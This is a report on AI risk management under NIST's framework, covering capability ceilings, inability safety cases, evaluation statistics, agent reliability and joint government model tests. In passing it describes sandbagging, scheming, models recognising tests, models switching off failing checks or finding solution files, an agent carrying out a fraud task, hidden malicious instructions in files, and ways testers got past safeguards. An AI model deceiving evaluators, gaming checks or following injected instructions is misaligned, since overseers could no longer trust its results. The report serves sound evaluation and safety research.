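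The same score can also lead the two testers to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model completes a task in one try out of ten. An attacker can keep trying, and ten independent tries give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An assistant that handled one claim in ten correctly would be useless to the insurer. Under Measure 2.5, the insurer has to demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and evidence of the model's best performance does little to show that.

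A success on a capability test proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. So even a strongly elicited test doesn't establish an upper bound, although people often describe its result that way. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its trends report that it may generally underestimate the ceiling. In mid-2026 AISI showed that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. It concluded that tests with smaller computing budgets can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Anyone who copies an AISI score into a risk record should also copy the computing budget, if AISI has published it.

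The insurer can use a ceiling result if it records how the test differed from its own product. Suppose AISI's agent could run code and browse the internet, while the claims assistant can do neither. The AISI result then probably overstates what a customer could achieve through the assistant. The result becomes more relevant if the insurer later connects the assistant to other software. The insurer can record these differences under Measure 2.5, which also covers how far results apply beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed.

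### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The organisation sets its own risk tolerance (Map 1.5), which NIST describes as its "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That works well when the organisation bears the risk. If the claims assistant overpays some customers, the insurer loses money and can decide how much it is prepared to lose.

In the example, the £40 million cost of the attacks falls on small firms that may never have used the model or heard of its developer, while the developer earns the revenue. A limit based on how much risk the developer is willing to accept could therefore be far too high.

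NIST points out that residual risk directly affects users and communities, and that laws, industry norms and policymakers can influence an organisation's risk tolerance. But where no guidelines exist, it leaves organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. It says that development and deployment should stop safely if severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage those risks, but it doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe has to be before the risk counts as "present".

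Other industries have numerical limits for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". They stress that the Federal Aviation Administration, a public regulator, decides the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for giving minimal detail on how it determines the probability and severity of harm.

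In 2024 AISI argued that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds, and it had started to identify some itself. But it is not a regulator and cannot impose them. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), British policy is for regulators to focus on how people use AI in real-world contexts. That suits an insurer, which already answers to a financial regulator. It is less clear which regulator would set the limit for a general-purpose model whose misuse could harm firms in any sector.

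Researchers at UC Berkeley want public authorities to take over part of the decision about which risks are acceptable. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, they call for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal duty on developers to follow them, and regulators with enough power and money to enforce them. NIST argues for flexibility because acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the application. That is a good reason to let an insurer decide how many clumsy answers to tolerate, but not to let a developer decide how many attacks on other people's businesses are acceptable.

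### Different ranges of harm

NIST's AI RMF covers harms of almost every size to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment, including threats to civil liberties. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is much narrower. It prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI makes worse. Its six areas range from cyber misuse to AI's influence over people.

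The insurer is most likely to face more ordinary problems, such as an assistant that wrongly rejects claims, reveals a customer's medical details or treats some groups worse than others. NIST's framework covers the last two under Measure 2.10 (privacy) and Measure 2.11 (fairness). A report on cyber or biological capabilities contains no evidence about either, so if the insurer relied on AISI's findings alone, it would have to leave both entries blank.

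AISI's list still helps the insurer identify risks under Map. A team that thinks only about claims might never ask whether a stranger could use the assistant to write malware. AISI may leave a harm off its list even if it doesn't consider the harm minor, because it favours work that a government-backed body is best placed to do. The list also includes risks that aren't potential catastrophes. For example, AISI has studied how people use chatbots for emotional support, which matters to a company that makes a companion app.

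### When a capability test is enough

A capability test can still rule out a path to harm by itself if it shows that a model plainly cannot help with an attack. Nobody then needs to estimate the number of attackers or the harm from each success, so the test takes far less work than a full risk model. In the example, the success rate would stay at 1%, and the model would add no harm whether there were 1,000 attempts or a million, as long as it did not lead more people to try.

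Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set it out in steps:

1. A red team works out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The team designs proxy tasks. A system that fails these should also be unable to carry out the harmful plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to do them.

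The argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system does not gain the ability later, while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the users and the system would be. If these assumptions hold, the system would be too weak to cause the harm even if its maker published it with every restriction removed. The test should therefore be a ceiling test, since a model that fails with its safeguards on may simply have refused.

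Google DeepMind used an argument of this type for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The company sought to show that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and that proxy tasks showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The reviewers called the evaluations thoughtful and the argument unusually explicit.

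The tests support only half of that argument. The other half, the claim that a model needs both abilities, comes from published research and the company's own threat analysis. If a model could do severe harm without much stealth, a low stealth score would not rule out that harm, however careful the test. So even this argument requires a little risk modelling to establish which ability the harm depends on.

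The argument also gets weaker as models improve. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 they completed 50%. During 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience. It has therefore become hard to argue that the strongest models can't do anything useful in a cyber-attack.

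Where a gap remains, it may close quickly. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the longest task that models can complete is a quarter as long as the shortest dangerous one, two doublings would close the gap. That would take 16 months at the older estimate and a little over nine at the newer one. Newer models have since exceeded AISI's projections, so the gap could close even sooner. An organisation that records "the model cannot do this" should also record a date for retesting.

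A more capable model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes do this when a tester tells them to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence that they do it spontaneously.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that inability arguments are a reasonable place to start, but that models will eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds. Developers will then have to argue that nobody will use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. A capability test can no longer replace the estimates this requires of how well the safeguards work, who is likely to attack and how much damage an attack would do.

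### The Berkeley profile

The most detailed attempt to fit this kind of testing into NIST's framework comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, go through the AI RMF and add guidance for models that people can use for many purposes. They wrote it mainly for the developers of such models. They treat nine steps as the minimum:

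| High-priority step | AI RMF subcategories |
|---|---|
| Check all the other steps when deciding whether to go ahead | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the tasks for which the organisation has the information or ability | Govern 2.1 |
| Set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses | Map 1.1 |
| Identify whether impacts could be significant, severe or catastrophic | Map 5.1 |
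| Use red teams and adversarial testing | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks, even those that nobody can yet measure | Measure 1.1, Measure 3.2 |
| Put controls in place throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, Manage 2.3, Manage 2.4 |
| Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 |

Only one step in nine is testing, which suggests how much other work managing risk involves. The step under Govern 2.1 divides the work sensibly. The developer can test for dangerous capabilities because it has the model and the specialists. The insurer knows its own customers, so it should assess what could go wrong with their claims. The profile also advises companies in the insurer's position to ask the developer for the information needed to identify risks, and to report back any weaknesses they find.

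Barrett and colleagues go further than NIST on risk tolerance. They want a developer's thresholds to reflect what society widely regards as unacceptable, as well as what the developer is willing to accept. They also recommend considering a "margin of safety" between the threshold and the worst plausible failure, as engineers in other fields commonly do. Such a margin makes sense because ceiling tests tend to underestimate what a model can do.

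One of their examples is a threshold for AI agents. A developer would hold back an agent if it is capable enough, for example at advanced deception, to cause physical or psychological harm, if there is a substantial chance that it will not correctly follow human intentions, and if the developer cannot adequately prevent or detect this. Because the threshold covers both what the agent can do and how likely it is to go wrong, it is closer to a measure of risk than a capability score is.

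The guidance under Map 5.1 is for developers to consider how large an impact could be as well as how likely it is, especially if it would be irreversible. Several of the warning signs in the guidance concern correlated failures, in which one flaw causes harm in many places at once. The £40 million sum leaves these out because it only adds up separate attacks. If twenty insurers built on the same model and it was biased against one group of customers, all twenty might turn down people in that group.

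The profile's thresholds refer to a "substantial" chance of harm without giving a number, so the developer has to decide what counts as substantial. Barrett and colleagues say they may add a scoring system for impacts in a later version. For now, two developers could both follow the profile and reach different decisions about the same test result.

### Where frontier practice departs from risk management

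Ziosi and colleagues explain why such a number is hard to supply. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and listed 39 unsolved problems. They sorted these into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to carry out what people already agree on. Nearly half are conflicts with established risk management.

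Safety engineers normally express acceptable risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. Frontier developers more often use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra protections, as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that this tends to ignore outside conditions, such as how many attackers there are. Judging how strong the protections should be is also difficult, because nobody has tied them to a particular accident or attack. In their view, evaluations "alone cannot express risk", and there is little guidance on how to combine them with other evidence.

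They also criticise the way developers use marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. The £40 million in the example is a marginal risk. If the next model raises the success rate from 3% to 5%, it adds another 20 successes and £40 million in harm, so a developer that accepted the first increase has the same reason to accept the second. Over the two increases, however, total harm rises from £20 million to £100 million a year. Some developers use their own previous model as the baseline and others use a competitor's, which makes a gradual rise easy to miss. An organisation can guard against this by recording the total as well as the increase.

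Developers usually decide separately whether each risk is acceptable, and say little about the combined total. It isn't obvious how to add a risk of cyber-attacks to a risk of discrimination, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release. Manage 1.1 of the AI RMF leaves that decision to the organisation.

AI developers aren't always wrong to depart from established methods. Unlike frontier AI, aviation and nuclear systems change slowly and have long operating records. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that some traditional tools, such as cost-benefit analysis, are a poor fit for severe and uncertain harms, and that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision. They deliberately propose no solutions. Their criticism of capability thresholds is still convincing, because the thresholds leave out information about attackers and consequences that matters however new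 the technology is.

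## How reliable evaluation results are

A developer that sets a capability threshold needs to know whether a model is above or below it. The score comes from a limited set of tasks, a limited number of tries and one way of grading, so a second test could easily give a different figure. This uncertainty affects an organisation's test records (Measure 2.1), its evidence of reliability (Measure 2.5) and its check on the tests themselves (Measure 2.13). Since NIST released the framework, researchers have measured how inaccurate a test can be, and NIST has started to publish guidance on evaluation methods.

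### More tasks or more tries

Suppose a developer has promised extra protections for any model that can complete half of a certain class of cyber tasks. An evaluator gives one of the developer's models 40 such tasks and lets it try each one 10 times. The model succeeds in 240 of the 400 runs, or 60%.

The textbook calculation treats the 400 runs as independent, like coin tosses. The standard error is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 55% to 65%. By this calculation, the model is clearly above 50%.

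The runs aren't independent, though. If the model doesn't know a technique that a task requires, it will probably fail all ten tries, and the tenth failure adds almost no information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between tries at the same task. It is 0 if two tries at one task are no more alike than tries at two different tasks, and 1 if the model always gets the same result on a given task. With m tries per task, the variance of the overall score grows by a factor called the design effect:

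design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten tries and a correlation of 0.5, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 400 runs provide only as much information as about 73 independent ones, so the standard error rises to 5.7 points and the interval widens to about 49% to 71%. The model has probably passed the threshold, but the test no longer shows it clearly.

The table gives the interval for other ways of designing the test, with the same score and the same correlation.

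| Test | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 try each | 40 | 45% to 75% |
| 40 tasks, 5 tries each | 200 | 48% to 72% |
| 40 tasks, 10 tries each | 400 | 49% to 71% |
| 40 tasks, 100 tries each | 4,000 | 49% to 71% |
| 80 tasks, 5 tries each | 400 | 52% to 68% |
| 400 tasks, 1 try each | 400 | 55% to 65% |

Running each of the 40 tasks 100 times would take ten times as many runs as the original test and leave the interval almost unchanged. If another 40 suitable tasks were available, running all 80 tasks five times each would take the same number of runs as the original test, and the whole interval would lie above 50%.

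Fields outside AI have long had this problem. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues) discusses it for defence equipment, where results within a group, such as those from the same day, tend to be similar.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The wide interval applies to the whole class of cyber tasks, of which the 40 are a sample. An evaluator who cares only about those 40 can ignore the uncertainty from sampling tasks, which narrows the interval to about 57% to 63%. The textbook interval of 55% to 65% is therefore slightly too wide for the 40 tasks and much too narrow for the whole class.

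*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Evaluators often publish a single figure without specifying which they mean. A capability threshold usually concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in a benchmark.

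To estimate it, Keller and colleagues use a generalised linear mixed model, a technique that is well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple model of this type, for answers that are either right or wrong, looks like this:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − dⱼ, where dⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly, aᵢ is the AI model's ability, and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1 for any ability and difficulty. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as a fixed number and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with spread σ. An AI model with an ability of 0.4 has a 60% chance of answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0) correctly, a 17% chance on a hard one (d = 2) and a 92% chance on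 an easy one (d = −2).

For generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages the probability over the whole bell curve, which includes questions nobody has written yet. Like ρ in the cyber example, the spread σ reflects how alike the tries at any one question are. A larger σ means that the questions differ more in difficulty, which makes tries at the same question more alike.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier language models and three common benchmarks. The mixed model's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but had narrower intervals. According to NIST's summary page, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company that picks the model with the higher score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, might therefore see no advantage on other questions of the same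 kind.

The method also shows where the errors are. Models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about small tables of data and one about whether a logical argument is valid. On the table questions, each question tended to get the same result every time, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from models changing their answers to the same question. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. An evaluator who sorts questions by such labels could easily misjudge what a model's score on the "hard" ones means.

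A mixed model gives narrower intervals than a plain average but needs more assumptions, although NIST notes that the model also provides some ways to check them. Generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If all 40 cyber tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, it would apply to other such contests but not to real break-ins.

AISI uses the same family of methods. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's version, which can handle tasks grouped within benchmarks and separate the effects of different test conditions.

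### NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests

NIST's companion document, NIST AI 800-2, covers the whole evaluation process, in which statistics come late. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It was still a draft in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or independently test AI. It covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST plans guidelines for other types of evaluation.

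Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. The table follows its numbering.

| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and benchmarks | Define what the evaluation is for (1.1); choose benchmarks that serve that purpose (1.2) |
| 2. Running the test | Design a protocol that balances comparability, realism, cost and the model's best performance (2.1); keep track of results (2.3); look for bugs (2.4) |
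| 3. Analysis and reporting | Quantify the uncertainty (3.1); share details and data, with results for single items as well as totals (3.2); qualify the claims (3.3) |

Practice 3.1 lists the same two sources of variation as the cyber example: randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. NIST warns that prompt format and the test environment may also shift the results in ways the statistics don't capture.

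An organisation that already keeps records by AI RMF subcategory could use the draft without much trouble. The protocol, code version and logs belong under Measure 2.1, and the interval and qualified claims belong under Measure 2.5. The reasons for choosing a benchmark and the list of bugs found in it are evidence for Measure 2.13.

### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

The Princeton researchers wrote to NIST because they thought the draft focused too much on accuracy. The AI RMF treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Accuracy doesn't measure reliability, because an agent that fails the same three of ten tasks on every run has the same accuracy as one that fails a different three each time. An organisation can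 avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it can't predict which tasks will fail.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

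| Dimension | Question | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, in the same way and at the same cost, each time? | Low consistency of results in all the models |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions? | Mostly good with faults and formats, uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Better matched in recent models, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
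| Safety | How often, and how badly, does it break the rules? | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

The consistency score for results is strict. For each task, the researchers take the share of successful tries, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

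Their overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions in the table. They report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run.

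Rabanser and colleagues describe the result as an industry-wide plateau, which fits GAIA better than τ-bench, where reliability improved moderately. The τ-bench evidence is also thin because it comes from only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, after other researchers found errors in the other 24. If tries at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, a score of 60% with five tries per task would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one software set-up per benchmark and had a language model judge safety violations. Their evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge is convincing, but it doesn't establish how reliable any particular product is.

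The insurer could apply the method to its own claims assistant. A customer who writes "my car got hit" should get the same decision as one who reports a collision, and a customer who submits the same claim twice should get the same decision both times. The results would be direct evidence for Measure 2.5. How reliable the assistant needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its decisions. An assistant that gets 90% right may be useful if a claims handler reviews every decision, but if its decisions are final, unpredictable errors in the other 10% reach customers directly.

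### Three joint exercises

Government institutes have also tested how well they can measure models together. The United States convened their international network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found three published joint exercises and no later one. The first was a pilot that the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran in November 2024. The other two, in 2025, were much larger, and in both the institutes cared more about the methods than the scores.

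| Strand | Test material | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, February 2025 | About 700 prompts in each of ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 |
| Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | Two, unnamed |
| Cyber, July 2025 | 119 capture-the-flag tasks, ten tries each | Two, unnamed, open-source |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the language exercise, in which the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards hold outside English. The prompts covered five categories of harm, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round a model's rules. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The translations varied in quality, and most of the results come from a single run.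 Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and only Australia and Japan repeated part of them independently. The results are therefore mostly one institute's measurements, checked by experts in nine languages, rather than a replication by several laboratories.

The fraud and data-leak strand revealed a bigger problem, which was that language models often graded runs differently from humans. Some tasks asked the agent to do something criminal. Others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or left out information that the agent needed to act safely. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders passed an average of about 46% of one model's runs and 23% of the other's. Two further language models graded the same runs. Depending on the language, one disagreed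 with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. If a judge passed one in five of the runs that people would fail, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 57%. Testing a few thousand more tasks would narrow the interval around 57% but wouldn't correct the error.

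The pass rate reflects both how safely an agent behaves and how well it can use its tools. In some of the innocent tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't operate its tools, even if it did nothing unsafe. Such breakdowns were common, at about 30% of innocent tasks in English. An organisation that read the low pass rates as a measure of dangerous behaviour would partly be measuring poor tool use. A check under Measure 2.13 should find this kind of flaw.

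For the cyber strand, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia used two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. The Cybench test had 40 tasks and ten tries at each, as in the worked example. The uncertainty fell over the first five tries and then levelled off, much as the formula predicts. On Intercode, one model had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other on 39. A single try at each task would have missed this variation on about half of the tasks.

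The testers also varied the prompts, the tools and the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), but the choice of benchmark affected the results more than any of these. One model solved about two-thirds of its Intercode runs and about a tenth of its Cybench runs, although both benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks. A "cyber score" is therefore close to useless if the record doesn't name the benchmark.

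Doubling the computing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) made almost no difference, even for a model that used up its budget on 81% of its failed Cybench runs. This model kept repeating plans that had already failed, and extra tokens gave it more time to repeat them. The result is therefore compatible with AISI's finding in 2026 that larger budgets bring out more ability.

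### What the institutes agree on

The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement in February 2026, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The network agreed that evaluators should decide the objective in advance and report methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. The settings should suit the purpose, whether that is to measure the model's best performance or its ordinary use. Even evaluators with little money should check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and present headline findings in a way that non-specialists can understand. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

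Few people would object to any of this, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary. The five open questions are more informative. The members and the companies they consulted had not settled whether evaluations should start from a model of how harm would come about, what to prioritise, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them. The lack of agreement on testing whole systems matters most to an insurer, because that is what it deploys.

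In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, turned some of the agreement into instructions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide builds on NIST's draft and is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It leaves out safeguard tests, uplift studies and most of what is specific to agents, which together make up much of AISI's own work. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

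### Tuning the test and reading the transcripts

The network's guide is most specific about elicitation. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will partly be reporting luck, because one prompt will happen to suit those particular questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. Its remedy, which it takes from AISI's own protocol, is to split the questions into three separate sets:

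- a handful, perhaps two to five, for getting to know how the model behaves;
- 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20 to 30% for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at until the tuning is over.

Holding back tasks for the final test protects the score from overfitting but makes it less precise. Out of 40 cyber tasks, about 10 would remain for the final test. With ten tries each and the same correlation as before, the interval around a score of 60% would run from about 37% to 83%. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. With only 40 tasks, an evaluator might do better to tune on a different benchmark and use all 40 for the score.

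Even a well-designed test can have faults that don't show in the total score. One Intercode prompt in the joint exercise gave the agent the wrong name for a file it had to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. Not all of those faults caused the failure, since a more capable agent might have worked around them, but they may have made both models look weaker than they were.

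Transcripts also show how a model fails. One of the two cyber models gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. The other rarely gave up, but in 55% of all its runs it produced nearly the same reasoning twice in a row. To find out what the first model could do at its best, an evaluator might try again with a prompt that discourages giving up.

Errors can inflate scores too. A model may look up the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or switch off a check it is failing. NAAIMES recommends cutting internet access where the task doesn't need it and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating. Evaluators then have to compare a sample of the scanner's verdicts with human ones, for the same reason they have to check an automatic judge.

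Staff from AISI and CAISI worked together on a procedure for this kind of review. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, includes code for one of AISI's open-source tools, and notes that the field still lacks a standard approach. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators first decide what the review is for, such as checking the score or predicting performance in real use. They should then confirm that the logs contain everything they need, because missing instructions, actions or outcomes are the most common obstacle.

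### Models that notice the test

Evaluators who read transcripts sometimes find that a model has recognised the test. In the fraud exercise, one task told the agent to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent did so, described its work as a simulation, and advised using such simulations responsibly. In the English runs, Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. They attribute much of this to unrealistic tools, such as a fake GitHub search that didn't accept the usual commands.

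The error could go in either direction. This agent may have gone along with the fraud because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test made it look less safe than it is. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. An evaluator who doesn't know which happened can't correct the score, even with a larger sample.

Counting the cases where a model mentions that it is being tested can miss others. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this remains an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any recognition they see and discuss how it might have affected the results. More realistic tools should reduce the problem, but nobody can yet show that they have removed it.

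### What a common standard could fix

If AISI and a company's own testers got different scores for the same model, they would first have to rule out differences in method. One team might have averaged the results of ten tries at each task, while the other counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Intercode, where about half the tasks had mixed results across tries, that choice alone could change the score considerably. A common standard would remove many such differences, or at least make them visible. It could also require uncertainty intervals that account for repeated tries, a statement of which accuracy the score measures, separate questions for tuning, and complete logs. All of these methods already exist, so the main obstacle is getting people to use them.

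A standard can require an evaluator to report that the interval runs from 49% to 71%, but narrowing it takes new tasks and experts to write them. A standard also can't expose a mistake that all evaluators share. If all the institutes had used the original τ-bench with its 24 faulty tasks, their scores might have agreed closely and still been wrong.

Standardising on public benchmarks could make inflated scores more common. The more widely people use a benchmark, the more likely its questions are to end up in a developer's training data, and a model trained on the answers will score too high. Private questions reduce this risk. NIST has launched a voluntary programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It starts with few datasets and tasks, and NIST has cautioned against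 reading too much into the early results.

A standard cannot decide whether a test is relevant to a particular organisation. NIST's newest draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), instead gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. An insurer that followed it could test whether its assistant handles claims correctly, which no public cyber or science benchmark measures. The result would be more relevant, but the insurer couldn't compare it directly with another company's.

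## What government tests of frontier models have reported

An insurer choosing a model can also read the test reports that governments have published. Each report covers one or a few models, tested at a particular time with particular tools, so readers have to judge how far the findings apply to their own situation.

### The joint tests of 2024 and the safeguard work of 2025

On 2 April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test advanced models together. They published a joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November that year, and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

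The business magazine Raconteur later summarised the results. Overall, o1 performed about as well as GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and posed similar cyber risks, but it had problems with reliability and tool use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than the comparison models in biological research, engineering and reasoning. Testers also found several ways past its safeguards.

A risk team should file the institutes' own reports, with their dates and the exact model versions, rather than copy Raconteur's summary into its records. The summary dates AISI's founding to 2024 instead of 2023, credits AISI alone with the joint tests, and omits scores and margins of error.

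For Anthropic and OpenAI, the tests were evidence for Measure 1.3, which covers independent assessors, because neither institute had built the models. For a customer such as the insurer, the tests cover one component of its product, so they fit better in its records under Manage 3.2, which covers monitoring the pre-trained models an organisation builds on. Both models are now two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

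In 2025, AISI and CAISI collaborated voluntarily with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards. Testers reported weaknesses, and both companies changed their safeguards in response. AISI described its part of the work in September 2025, and NIST's list of updates has an entry on CAISI's work with leading American developers.

This gives the developers more to record than a score does. They can record the weakness as evidence under Measure 2.7 (security and resilience) and the change as evidence under Manage 1.3 (responses to high-priority risks). A customer learns that the developer acts on outside findings, but not how many weaknesses remain, because a tester who searched for longer might have found more.

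### Kimi K3

In 2026 the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment a week later, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

The assessment covers only cyber capabilities. One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Partial progress counts towards the score. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose on the target. The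 strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

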